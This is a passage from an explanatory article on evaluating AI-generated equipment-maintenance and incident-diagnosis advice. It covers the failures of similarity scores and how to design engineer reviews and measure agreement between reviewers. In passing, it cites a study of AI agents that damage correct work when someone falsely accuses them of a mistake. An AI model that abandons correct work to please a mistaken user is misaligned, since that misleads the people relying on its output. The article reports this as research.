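| Root cause | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 79.3 | 12.4 | 33 |
| Fix | GPT-4.1 | 77.8 | 10.4 | 49 |
| Fix | Qwen3-32B | 78.0 | 9.1 | 28 |
| Fix | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76.0 | 8.6 | 20 |

On root causes, the DeepSeek model had the lowest scores, but the readers accepted about as many of its answers as of the others'. On fixes, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B had almost the same BERTScore, but the readers accepted 49 answers from one and 28 from the other. ROUGE-L ranked the three models correctly on fixes, with less than two points between first and last. The comparison is approximate because the scores cover all the incidents and the readers judged only a sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 21 fixes.

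Tran and colleagues explain how a wrong diagnosis can score well. Published root causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom users noticed and B is the cause. The incident summary already contains A, so a model can repeat it and guess at B. In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model wrote that file uploading had failed, probably because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". This answer scored high even though it repeated the symptom and missed the cause. The oil answer for the turbine also repeats the symptom. All five of its matching words come from "bearing temperature rise due to", and the temperature rise was in the alert.

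The benchmark also reports the best score among each model's five most confident answers. Identifying that answer requires the reference text, so an operator handling a live incident could not reliably choose it. For BLEU, the best-of-five score is often lower than the score for the most confident answer alone (1.74 against 2.25 for GPT-4.1 on Azure), which would be impossible if both used the same formula. Probably one pools word counts across all incidents and the other averages the incidents' individual scores.

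Tran and colleagues acknowledge that similarity does not always capture causal correctness. They kept the scores partly so that others could compare the results with earlier studies, including one at Microsoft, which also included interviews with the engineers responsible for the incidents. They also argue that shared technical terms, such as the name of a service, show whether a model has identified the key elements of an incident. They decided against using a model as a judge because models tend to score their own output higher, general-purpose models lack the specialist knowledge, and scores vary with the prompt and between runs.

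Comparability is a good reason to report a score, but it doesn't show that the score measures correctness. The objection about specialist knowledge also applies to BERTScore, which relies on a much smaller and older language model. The objection about changing marks is stronger, because a similarity score is always the same for the same two texts. The researchers plan to try a model judge in future work.

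### Matching the house style

Maintenance logs provide many references, but each one also reflects how a particular mechanic writes. Kumar, Farahat and Gupta (2025), in *Predicting Maintenance Actions from Historical Logs using Domain-Specific LLMs*, used aircraft logs from the University of North Dakota to test how well models could predict what a mechanic did about a given problem. The top model depended on the score. When the models had no examples to follow, the small Gemma-3-4B scored highest on overlap of words and word pairs, while GPT-4o scored highest on BLEU, cosine similarity and BERTScore.

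Further training on the logs raised Gemma's BLEU by up to 89% and its BERTScore by about 2%. One of the paper's examples suggests that much of such a gain can come from style. A rocker arm and push rod in an engine's first cylinder had worn on the exhaust side, and the mechanic wrote "REMOVED & REPLACED ROCKER ARM & PUSH ROD."

| Model | Prediction | BLEU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, after training | # REPLACED CYLINDER ROCKER ARM & PUSH ROD. | 0.54 | 0.80 |
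| Gemma, before training | # REPLACE CYLINDER ROCKER ARM AND PUSH ROD. | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | REPLACED #1 CYLINDER EXHAUST ROCKER ARM AND PUSH ROD. | 0.09 | 0.74 |

Gemma's two answers describe the same job, but BLEU rose fivefold between them because of a verb ending and an ampersand. Of the three answers, only GPT-4o's identifies the cylinder and the side, which a mechanic would need to know, and it scores lowest.

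The logs contained 3,595 different problems. The researchers left out 736 of them because mechanics had recorded between 2 and 19 different actions for each. This left one reference per problem but removed the problems with several references, which are the ones BLEU suits best. A problem with only one recorded action may have other good solutions, and the test counts them as errors.

Word overlap can fail even on the name of a part. In *Enginuity*, Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026) had models describe the numbered parts in diagrams from US military manuals. A model might write "self-locking nut" where the manual has "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE". The paper's overlap score splits text only at spaces, so it treats "nut" and "nut," with a comma as different words and finds no overlap between the two descriptions. Embedding similarity was two to six times as high as overlap, and the researchers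 take this as confirmation that the paraphrases were correct. But the higher score cannot confirm this, because the two scores use different scales and even the names of unrelated parts have some embedding similarity.

Chen, Darko and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models replace human experts?*, applied similarity to a broader kind of advice. They asked four chatbots about the challenges of making existing buildings more energy-efficient and compared the answers with a benchmark from human experts. The chatbots identified challenges well but ranked them less reliably. Similarity is a fairly good measure of identification, because a good answer has to mention the same topics as the experts, but it is a weaker measure of ranking, because two lists can contain the same challenges in a different order.

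The study found no significant differences among the chatbots, including their advanced versions. The chatbots may have been equally good, or the scores may have been too coarse to separate them. The scores also could not show that an answer included a challenge the experts had missed, because adding one would make the answer less similar to theirs.

### Long diagnoses and opposite conclusions

Similarity scores can also miss the end of a long text. Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, studied diagnoses of Wi-Fi faults based on recordings of network traffic. One common similarity model accepts at most 512 tokens (words or word fragments) for both texts together, while a single diagnosis often has more than 800. The software cuts off the rest without warning, including the conclusion, which usually comes at the end. Two diagnoses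 could agree on how a device joined the network, disagree on whether the connection then failed, and still score high. An evaluator can avoid this by counting the tokens first or by scoring the conclusion separately.

Short texts that contradict each other can also get a high ROUGE-L score. Henry and colleagues give the example of "after reassociation, the four-way handshake completed" and the same sentence with "completed" replaced by "was interrupted". The handshake is an exchange of four messages that secures the connection, so the first sentence reports a success and the second a failure. Their ROUGE-L is 10/13, or 0.77.

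The researchers add that "similarity is symmetric, but diagnostic agreement is directional". Suppose the reference diagnosis is a misaligned turbine shaft, and the model's diagnosis is a mechanical problem with the bearing. The model's answer is true but too vague to act on. If the two texts swap places, the model's diagnosis is more specific than the reference, which could be very useful. Cosine similarity, BERTScore's F1 and ROUGE-L with β = 1 give the same score in both cases. BLEU and METEOR can give different scores, but only because they treat missing and extra words differently.

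To produce each reference in this study, an engineer wrote notes on a recording, one Claude model wrote a separate analysis, and another Claude model combined the two. This biased the scoring against models with a different style, which could lose marks without making any diagnostic error. A version of the researchers' system that closely followed the same process scored 0.964, against 0.957 for their full system, and they attribute the gap to this bias. A difference of 0.007 is weak evidence, but the concern is reasonable whenever a model is tested against references it helped to write.

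Henry and colleagues propose splitting the reference into separate claims about which messages in the recording show the fault, what type each one is, and what the conclusion should be. A program can check the messages and their types exactly. Their scoring penalizes missing a decisive message five times as heavily as missing a routine one. They left the check of the conclusion for future work, so their results show whether a system found the right evidence, but not whether it interpreted that evidence correctly. In one of their cases, for example, a model cited real messages about a failed secure lookup of a web address and concluded that the lookup had failed altogether, although an ordinary lookup then succeeded.

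*Smart Building Recommendations with LLMs* (Papaioannou, Korkas and Kosmatopoulos, 2025) made a similar change for advice about heating and ventilation. Advice for the wrong part of a building can have almost the same wording as the reference, so the paper's program sorts sentences by zone, compares them only within the same zone, and deducts marks for zones that the reference does not mention. This catches misplaced advice, but the program would still have trouble distinguishing "raise the thermostat" from "lower the thermostat" in the right zone.

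### Changing one word

A simple test is to reverse an instruction and see how its score changes. The rule about the turbine's bearing is "never replace the liner before finding the cause". If a model leaves out "never", the remaining seven words still match in order, so the instruction scores 0.93 (14/15) on ROUGE-L and 0.87 on BLEU. A correct paraphrase, "find out what went wrong before fitting a new liner", scores 0.11 on ROUGE-L and zero on BLEU. An evaluator relying on either score would therefore prefer the reversed instruction, which would ruin the new liner.

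Embeddings reduce the penalty for paraphrasing, but they often miss a negation that reverses the meaning. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated as almost equivalent. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. One model gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

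Across a larger set of sentences, the models scored a very close paraphrase as more similar to the original than the negation was in 77% of cases. For pairs that people rated as only roughly equivalent, the negation scored higher than the paraphrase 52% of the time. Two engineers describing the same repair will often differ at least as much as the sentences in these pairs. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed by only two words had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

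Researchers have tried to make similarity scores more sensitive to negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) introduced a version of an existing score with extra training on negated sentences, and Cao gives more weight to the parts of an embedding that reflect negation. But many errors that reverse the meaning of a maintenance instruction contain no negation, such as "open" for "close" or "after" for "before". An evaluator can test any score by writing a reversed version and a correct paraphrase of each of about 50 references. If the reversed versions often score higher than the paraphrases, the score is unsafe for choosing between instructions.

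Leaving out a vital step also lowers the score only slightly, because ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight. Suppose a repair procedure has 100 words, and eight of them tell the technician to isolate the turbine, meaning to cut off its energy sources and lock them off. This step could save the technician's life. A model that omits it but reproduces the other 92 words exactly has a ROUGE-L of 184/192, or 0.96. A model that keeps the isolation step but rewords a quarter of the procedure, at the same length, scores about 0.75.

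BERTScore also misjudges details. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations by their similarity to a reference. One translation had "English" where the reference had "German", and people ranked it 558th but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of 5 feet 11 inches, and people ranked it 124th but BERTScore ranked it 551st. A recommendation with the right temperature in Celsius could likewise score too low if the reference uses Fahrenheit.

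Similarity scores cannot show that an answer is better than the reference, because a copy of the reference gets the highest score and any improvement departs from it. In the weather radar case, a model that recommended inspecting the antenna drive would have been right but scored poorly against the first work order.

### Where similarity is useful

Similarity scores work best when the generated text should be nearly identical to the reference. Suppose a company changes the instructions it gives its model. It can rerun 200 earlier alerts and compare each new recommendation with the old one, which engineers have already approved. Engineers should then read the recommendations with low similarity scores, which may be better or worse than the old ones. They might need to read only 15 texts instead of 200. They should also read a few with high scores, because losing a word like "never" would barely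 change the score.

Overlap can also show whether a recommendation mentions the right parts. If the reference concerns a journal bearing and the model discusses a fuel pump, the score will be low. For this purpose, a search for a short list of required terms is easier to interpret than an average over every word, though it would still count "the alignment is fine" as a mention of alignment.

Comparisons between two systems are most informative when the systems are nearly identical, for example the same model with two different search tools. Their wording and length will then be similar, so a difference in score is more likely to come from the content. Gemma before and after training was not such a pair, because the training also taught it how mechanics write. If both systems fill in the same short form, with separate fields for the part, the fault and the action, some of these style differences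 disappear and the evaluator can see which field changed.

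## Setting up a review by engineers

Engineers are better than similarity scores at recognising a correct diagnosis in unfamiliar wording, but two engineers can disagree about the same text. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) asked two engineers to review a language model's explanations of 12 software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Both engineers knew how each failure had been fixed and rated the model's three best explanations on the same five-point scale. One found an acceptable explanation for 9 of the failures and the other for only 4.

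If the researchers had asked only one engineer, they would have reported either 9 or 4 without knowing that another engineer could arrive at the other number. A careful procedure reduces such disagreement and measures what remains. Suppose a company wants to compare two models on 60 past turbine alerts.

### Choosing the cases and the reviewers

A random sample of alerts will consist mostly of common, mild faults, so the company should draw a second group from the rare and severe ones, say 20 of the 60, and report the two groups separately. If a model is right in 36 of the 40 ordinary cases (90%) and 10 of the 20 severe ones (50%), its overall score is 77%, but that figure depends on how many severe cases the company chose to include. If severe faults make up only 2% of real alerts, the model would be right about 89% of the time in practice, but that average would hide its errors in half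 of the severe cases, which matter most.

Seegers and colleagues chose their 12 failures to differ in six ways, including the symptom, the size of the fix and whether the person reporting the failure had suggested a cause. A selection like this shows whether a system handles varied failures, but not how often it would succeed on ordinary ones, and the researchers don't generalize from it.

The reviewers should know the equipment and have no stake in the model, but these aims can conflict. For *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues asked Microsoft engineers to review suggestions for incidents they had resolved themselves, because even experts struggle to judge an incident they did not work on. Some of the engineers could not clearly remember incidents from two months earlier. They also had a stake in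 the answer, since the recorded cause was usually their own conclusion. An engineer who had misdiagnosed an incident would probably reject the correct cause if the model suggested it.

For the turbines, the company could use engineers from another plant and give them the full case file. The engineer who handled the alert can answer their factual questions, such as when the next planned stop was, without rating anything.

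### Before the reviewers see the advice

The reviewers need written instructions and a few practice cases. If one engineer accepts "a mechanical problem with the bearing" as a diagnosis and another does not, they should find this out while working through the practice cases and agree on a rule. The company then stops changing the instructions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of how AI agents damage correct work when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake, includes a review protocol that finalizes the definitions before anyone draws the sample.

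For each case, the reviewer first gets only the information the monitoring team had when the alert arrived. The reviewer writes down the probable cause, what to do next, how soon, and how confident they are, and then reads the models' advice. A fluent explanation can make its conclusion seem obvious, and a reviewer who has already written "check the alignment" is more likely to notice that the model's advice omits it. The written diagnoses also show how hard the case was. Experts at a robotics company followed this order in *Diagnosing Robotics Systems Issues with Large Language Models* (2024), and they were highly confident in only 32% of their diagnoses.

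When a case has a confirmed cause, the company should reveal it only after the reviewers have rated everything. The reviewers can then rate the diagnosis a second time, and the company keeps both ratings. The Volvo engineers saw the fix before they rated anything, and Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that this exposes some of the ratings to hindsight bias. Someone who knows that the turbine bearing was misaligned may regard an oil check as a waste of time, though it was a sensible first step when all anyone knew was the temperature.

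Reviewers should not know which model wrote which text. At Volvo, each engineer got the cases in a different random order, and the researchers shuffled the explanations within each case and hid the system's own ranking. Even with the names removed, reviewers may recognize a model that always writes in bullet points, so the company should put all the advice into the same layout. It can also ask reviewers to guess which model wrote each text. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

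Mixing in some recommendations by human analysts gives the model's ratings a point of comparison. A model's average rating of 3.4 is hard to interpret alone, but much easier to interpret if the plant's own analysts average 3.5 under the same conditions.

### What to ask

A single question about quality would combine problems that need different fixes. Ahmed and colleagues asked about correctness and readability separately. The root causes written by RoBERTa, an older model, averaged 1.56 out of 5 for correctness but 3.56 for readability. The model produced only 160 different root causes for 2,621 incidents, so its answers were generic and rarely helped, even though they were easy to read.

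For the turbine alerts, the reviewers could answer these questions about each recommendation:

| Subject | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | How well does the text identify the probable fault? | 1 to 5, with a description of each level |
| Evidence | Are the observations in the case file, and do they support the diagnosis? | Yes, partly, no |
| Action | Would these steps, in this order, find or repair the fault? | 1 to 5, with a description of each level |
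| Urgency | Is the deadline reasonable? | Too early, reasonable, too late, missing |
| Harm | Could following the text injure someone or damage the machine? | No, or yes with a description of how |

The descriptions matter because "4 out of 5" means little by itself. On the Volvo scale, an explanation got a 5 if an engineer who followed it would write the actual fix. It got a 4 if the mechanism was partly wrong but the fix would still be in the right place, and a 3 if it identified only the right subsystem or a contributing factor. An explanation that "restates the symptom as its own cause", repeating only the A in "A due to B", got a 2.

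Every question also needs a "cannot tell" option. Without it, reviewers who lack the necessary facts would have to guess, and their guesses would be counted as judgments. The company should report how often reviewers chose this option. If they chose it for a third of the deadlines, the case files probably lack the maintenance schedule.

Finally, reviewers give a reason for each answer. In the protocol from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, experts quote the message or event that supports each label. Lukens and Ali had graders record reasons only when the answer was "no" or "partially". That saves time, but it does not show when a grader accepted an answer for the wrong reason.

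### An early scoring rubric

Lukens and Ali published one of the first rubrics for this kind of advice in 2023, adapting it from a study of ChatGPT on medical licensing questions. To count as accurate, a response had to identify the central concept, answer correctly, be specific and be physically sound. Graders also noted unrelated material, invented content and contradictions, and rated the response's specificity from 1 to 5. For maintenance recommendations, Lukens and Ali added checks for whether a person could follow the instructions and whether the text was free of safety problems.

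Most of these questions allowed the answer "partially". Lukens and Ali calculated the results twice, counting "partially" once as a yes and once as a no, which shows how much the results depend on those answers. They also point out that partial credit can be inappropriate for a physical system, where an answer that is not fully correct may simply be wrong.

The wording of the safety question can cause errors. It was phrased as a statement that the response "does not contain safety issues", so "yes" meant safe, and a tired grader who spots a hazard may well tick "yes" by mistake. "Could this harm someone?" is easier to answer correctly. The rubric also had no separate questions about urgency or the order of steps.

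The researchers used the rubric mainly on two exams with known answers. Two authors graded one exam, and four engineers with more than 25 years' experience graded the other. The researchers reported recommendations for only one problem, a sudden change in vibration at a gas turbine's compressor bearing, which they described to ChatGPT in three ways. The responses were too general and too long for an analyst to use, and only one of the three put safety precautions first. This result is about older models, but it is still a good reason to include the same case in several wordings.

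### Ratings, pairwise comparisons and checklists

A rating can show whether advice is good enough to use, and the company can compare it with next year's ratings. The main weakness of ratings is that some reviewers are stricter than others. If a strict engineer rates one model and a lenient engineer rates the other, the second model will look better. Each reviewer should therefore rate both models on the same cases.

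In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer reads two recommendations for the same alert and picks the better one. The reviewer's strictness then hardly matters, and people can often detect a difference too small to change a rating. But the better recommendation may still be dangerous, so reviewers need the option "neither is acceptable". The work also grows quickly with the number of models, from one comparison per alert for two models to 28 for eight if every pair is compared.

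A checklist divides the judgement into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the text tell the technician to isolate the turbine before opening it?" Reviewers tend to agree on the answers, and a missing step is hard to overlook. But a checklist covers only what its author thought of, and a bad recommendation can still score nine out of ten if the one item it fails is isolation.

The best plan for the turbine company is to use a checklist for evidence and known hazards, ratings for the cause and the action, and one overall preference at the end. A company that only needs to choose between two models it already considers safe could rely on preferences alone and save most of the review time.

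### Settling disagreements without erasing them

Reviewers should submit their answers before they discuss them, and nobody should overwrite those answers. *PHMForge* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents in industrial maintenance, shows how to handle disagreements between reviewers. Pairs of experts rated 30 of the tasks on a four-point scale without seeing each other's scores. On 7 tasks (23%), they differed by at least two points on at least one question. Each expert then reread those tasks with the other's scores in view. If they still disagreed about a task, they discussed it with a third expert present. They revised six of the tasks and replaced the seventh.

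These experts were reviewing test tasks and could rewrite them until everybody was satisfied. Reviewers of advice can't rewrite it, and some of their disagreements will be legitimate, such as which turbine check should come first.

The protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* settles disputes that need a verdict by bringing in a third expert, who reads both sets of reasons and the original case. This is safer than asking two colleagues to reach a consensus, because the junior one may give way. The company should publish the final verdict alongside the original answers and calculate agreement only from the original answers. Lukens and Ali's final scores were consensus scores, which don't show how often the graders first disagreed.

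### Three reviews compared

Published reviews often follow only part of this procedure. In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), Microsoft researchers repeated the 2023 interviews in a shorter form. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more tightly controlled review of reports on bearing faults in rotating machinery. All three reviews used scales from 1 to 5.

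| | Ahmed and colleagues | Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues | Chen, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 25 engineers, of 50 invited, who had resolved the incidents | 18 engineers responsible for the incidents | 3 people with experience in vibration analysis and maintenance |
| Material | Causes and fixes from six models | Causes for 28 incidents from four models | 100 pairs of reports from two versions of one model |
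| Standard | Helpful and relevant, compared with the actual cause or fix | Helpful and relevant, compared with the actual cause | Consistent with the evidence record and with vibration analysis practice |
| Main result | Best model averaged 2.88 for causes and 3.16 for fixes | 1.72 for the older model, 2.47 for GPT-4 | 3.54 before extra training, 4.50 after |
| Agreement between reviewers | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

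Both Microsoft studies call their measure "correctness", but a suggestion can be helpful and relevant without being correct. Therefore, an average of 2.88 can't be converted into a share of correct diagnoses.

The 2023 procedure also favoured the newer models. The engineer saw five suggestions from each of the four GPT models, picked the most relevant and rated only that one, but saw only one suggestion from each of the two older models. An engineer handling a live incident could not rely on that choice, which is also a problem with the best-of-five scores in *CloudIR-Bench*. The selection may also be why a GPT-3 model fine-tuned (trained further) on past incidents averaged only 1.72 in the 2024 study, while similar models had averaged between 2.40 and 2.88 a year earlier. The two studies also used different incidents, so their averages are not comparable.

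Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues describe the rise from 1.72 to 2.47 as a 43.5% improvement. Such percentages are arbitrary on a scale that starts at 1. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the averages would be 0.72 and 1.47, and the improvement would be 104%, although the difference would still be 0.75 points.

They also report that the average rises to 2.95 when they exclude incidents linked to another incident that caused them. The paper's figures are consistent only if there were 32 ratings, not 28, and the researchers excluded eight, all of them 1s. Excluding these incidents may be justified, since the model had no information about the other service. But an engineer on duty would not know which incidents to exclude, and a rule chosen after seeing the ratings can make any result look better. Seegers and colleagues avoided the second problem by fixing their analysis plan before the rating began.

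The rotating-machinery study had better controls. The evaluators worked independently and saw the two reports side by side, in random order and without the model's name. But they judged the reports against an evidence record that a separate program had produced from the vibration signal. It contained the program's diagnosis, an estimated vibration frequency and the times of any sudden impacts. If the program mistook damage on a bearing's inner ring for damage on the outer ring, a report that clearly explained the outer-ring fault could still earn a 5 for technical accuracy. The recordings came from laboratory bearings with known damage, so the researchers could have added a question about the true fault.

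The evaluators also preferred reports that recommended a repair when the evidence was strong over reports that recommended more checks. This preference is reasonable if the program's confidence is justified. For the turbine, where the wrong repair would ruin a new liner, one more check might be the better advice.

The paper gives the average rating as "3.54 ± 0.16". Whole-number ratings with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.50, so the 0.16 is probably the spread between the three evaluators' averages. Evaluators with similar averages can still disagree about particular reports. One evaluator could give the first 50 reports a 3 and the rest a 4, another could do the opposite, and both would average 3.5.

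### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of recommendations on which two reviewers give the same answer. It can look high by chance. Suppose two engineers accept or reject 100 recommendations:

| | Engineer B accepts | Engineer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A accepts | 85 | 5 |
| Engineer A rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But each accepts 90%, so even if they decided at random they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and thus agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieve:

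κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44,

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The low value here reflects a real problem. At least one engineer rejected 15 of the recommendations, and they agreed on only 5 of those. If the company is using the review to find bad advice, the 90% is misleading.

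Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the engineers both accepted 45, both rejected 45 and disagreed on the other 10, with each accepting five of those, they would again agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Kappa becomes almost useless when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a study of a hospital checklist, raters agreed 97% of the time on one such item, but kappa was 0.027. An evaluator should publish the table of counts with kappa so that readers can see how common each answer was.

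For the Volvo trucks, both engineers found an acceptable explanation for 4 failures, neither found one for 3, and only the more lenient engineer found one for the other 5. They agreed on 7 of 12 failures (58%), and kappa was 0.29.

Ordinary kappa treats any two different scores as equal disagreement, whether they are 4 and 5 or 1 and 5. For ordered answers, a weighted version penalises larger differences more. Fleiss' kappa is a measure similar to Cohen's for three or more reviewers. De Silva and colleagues used it for the nine people who answered their multiple-choice questions on maintenance. Pairs of them chose the same answer 55.4% of the time on average, and kappa was 0.40.

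Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It compares the average disagreement within each recommendation, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the recommendations, *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ.

With Krippendorff's alpha, the evaluator chooses a measure of disagreement to fit the type of answer: same or different for categories, distance in rank for ordered answers, or squared difference for numbers. Alpha works with any number of reviewers and with missing ratings, so it suits a review in which some engineers skip cases or answer "cannot tell".

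Suppose engineer A gives four recommendations 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and engineer B gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The squared difference is 1 for each recommendation, so *D*ₒ = 1. The average squared difference over all 28 pairs of the eight ratings is 3.43, so α = 1 − 1/3.43 = 0.71. The engineers rank the four recommendations identically, but α is below 1 because B gives each one a point less.

The Volvo engineers' alpha for the correctness of the explanations was 0.33, partly because one engineer was stricter. That engineer rated the explanations 0.47 points lower on average and accepted none that the other rejected. More practice cases might bring the ratings of two such reviewers closer together. If each had accepted explanations that the other rejected, their disagreement would more likely have been about the engineering.

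The intraclass correlation is for numerical ratings, especially when the evaluator plans to average them. It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between the recommendations. One common version for a single reviewer is

ICC = (*B* − *E*)/(*B* + (*k* − 1)*E*),

where *k* is the number of reviewers, *B* is the variation between recommendations, and *E* is the variation left after removing the average differences between recommendations and between reviewers. (Both are "mean squares" from an analysis of variance.) In the example with four recommendations, *E* is zero, because B is always exactly one point below A, so the ICC is 1. Another version, for absolute agreement, counts the difference in strictness as an error and gives 0.77. The company should use the first version if it only wants to rank recommendations that all the reviewers have rated. It needs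 the second if it will apply a fixed threshold, such as "use only advice rated 4 or higher".

Reports should also state whether an ICC applies to one reviewer or to the average of several. In *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, where listeners judged recorded speech, the same data gave 0.751 for a single listener and 0.99 for the average.

| Review | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers, separate categories such as accept and reject | Cohen's kappa |
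| Two reviewers, ordered answers | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha |
| Three or more reviewers, categories, no gaps | Fleiss' kappa or alpha |
| Any number of reviewers, with gaps or "cannot tell" | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical ratings that the evaluator will average | Intraclass correlation |

### How many reviewers and how many hours

Averaging several reviewers' ratings cancels some of their individual errors. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average, *R*, from the reliability of one reviewer, *r*, and the number of reviewers, *k*:

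*R* = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A plausible starting value is 0.32, the correlation between experts' ratings of single diagnoses in the robotics study. With five reviewers, the formula gives 1.6/2.28, or about 0.70.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

The first few reviewers improve the reliability of the average rating the most, and raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 takes 15 more reviewers. *Better Together* reports a similar pattern for ratings of written intelligence reports, where the reliability of the average was 0.498 with two raters, 0.608 with three and 0.897 with fifteen.

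The formula assumes that the reviewers are about equally reliable and that their errors are independent. If all five learned the same wrong rule about bearing temperatures, averaging will preserve the mistake and may make the result look more reliable.

The right number of reviewers per recommendation also depends on what the company is deciding. It needs several reviewers to judge a single recommendation, but it can compare two models' averages more precisely by spending the same effort on more cases, with fewer reviewers for each. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.32, the average from 500 recommendations with one reviewer each has a standard error about a third smaller than the average from 100 recommendations with five reviewers each. This works only if the company assigns reviewers to cases at random and each reviewer sees both models' advice for every case they review.

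Engineers' time is the main expense. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes to read a turbine case and write a diagnosis, and 10 minutes to rate each of the two models' recommendations. A pilot with a few cases would give better estimates. At 35 minutes per case, the 60 cases take one reviewer 35 hours and five reviewers 175 hours. Preparing the case files might take an hour each, or 60 hours, and three hours of practice per reviewer adds 15. If reviewers seriously disagree about 14 cases, roughly the rate in *PHMForge*, and three people spend 15 minutes on each, that adds about 10 hours. The total is around 260 hours.

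The 25 Microsoft interviews lasted 20 to 30 minutes each and took 8 to 13 hours of the engineers' time in total. They were short because the engineers already knew the incidents and did not write a new diagnosis. The *PHMForge* experts spent several hundred hours in all, although that included writing and testing the tasks.

The turbine company can save time by using all five reviewers only for the 20 severe cases, where it needs to know whether each recommendation is safe to follow. For the 40 ordinary cases, it can use two reviewers and rotate the pairs, so that no single pair's strictness affects all the results. This reduces the reviewing time from 175 hours to 105. The averages for the ordinary cases would still be useful for comparing the two models, but their reliability of about 0.48 would be too low to show whether any particular recommendation was good.

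## Where engineers' judgement goes wrong

Adding reviewers cancels only the errors they make independently. Several engineers can give the same wrong rating because their experience doesn't fit the case or because they have all seen the same advice. Most experiments on these errors come from medicine, and the few in engineering are small.

### Experience that does not fit the case

De Silva and colleagues built DiagnosticIQ, a set of 6,690 multiple-choice questions, from 118 monitoring rules and used it to compare working engineers with models. Each question lists the readings that triggered a rule and usually asks for the most likely explanation. The researchers tested 29 models, the newest from early 2026. The table weights the 16 types of equipment equally.

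| | Standard version | Version with ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.7% | 57.7% |
| Median of the 29 models | 61.7% | 37.5% |
| Lowest of the 29 models | 30.4% | 17.7% |
| Program that picks the option most similar to the question | 52.7% | 38.9% |

The top three models' scores are too close to rank them. Most rules produced dozens of questions, and a model that answers one of a rule's questions correctly tends to answer the others correctly too. The 5,180 questions that ask for the best option therefore provide about as much information as 130 independent ones.

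The 45.0% average for people came from nine practitioners, who each answered 40 of the questions without looking anything up. Their individual scores ranged from 25.0% to 67.5%. The models averaged 56.0% on the same 40 questions. Seven models scored higher than the best practitioner, though not by a statistically significant margin.

Familiarity with the equipment did not help. The researchers count four of the nine as having experience with chillers and air-handling units, which heat, cool and circulate a building's air. These four scored 43.8% on the questions about air-handling units, though they gave only 80 answers between them. When asked about their experience, only one of the four named air-handling units. Another wrote "HVAC", which includes them, and the other two mentioned chillers. The highest score among the nine came from someone who claimed only "basic familiarity" with this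 kind of work.

De Silva and colleagues conclude that the questions require specialist knowledge that daily work does not provide. But the questions may instead test knowledge of the benchmark's own rules. The answer marked correct is whichever one the rule's writers chose. One published example offers both "Belts are loose or broken" and "Broken Belt", although a broken belt fits both. On 12 of the 40 questions, none of the nine people chose the answer marked correct. The rule writers considered all 12 entry-level, but some of the answers marked correct are vague, such as "Larger AHU problem" (AHU means air-handling unit).

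The models may also score well partly because they recognise the rules. When the researchers reversed the comparisons in the conditions, so that "above" became "below", and added the option "None of the above", Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the original answer 63.4% of the time. But simple word matching explains little of the best models' success. The four leading models lost only about two points when the researchers masked words that the question shared with only one option.

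Testing certified specialists who did not write the rules could show why the practitioners scored 45%. If the specialists scored 80%, the practitioners probably lacked knowledge. If the specialists also scored 45%, the answer key would mostly reflect its authors' habits. De Silva and colleagues leave that study to future work. Meanwhile, a company choosing reviewers should not assume that someone who has worked near a machine can diagnose it from a list of readings.

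### Advice that becomes the starting point

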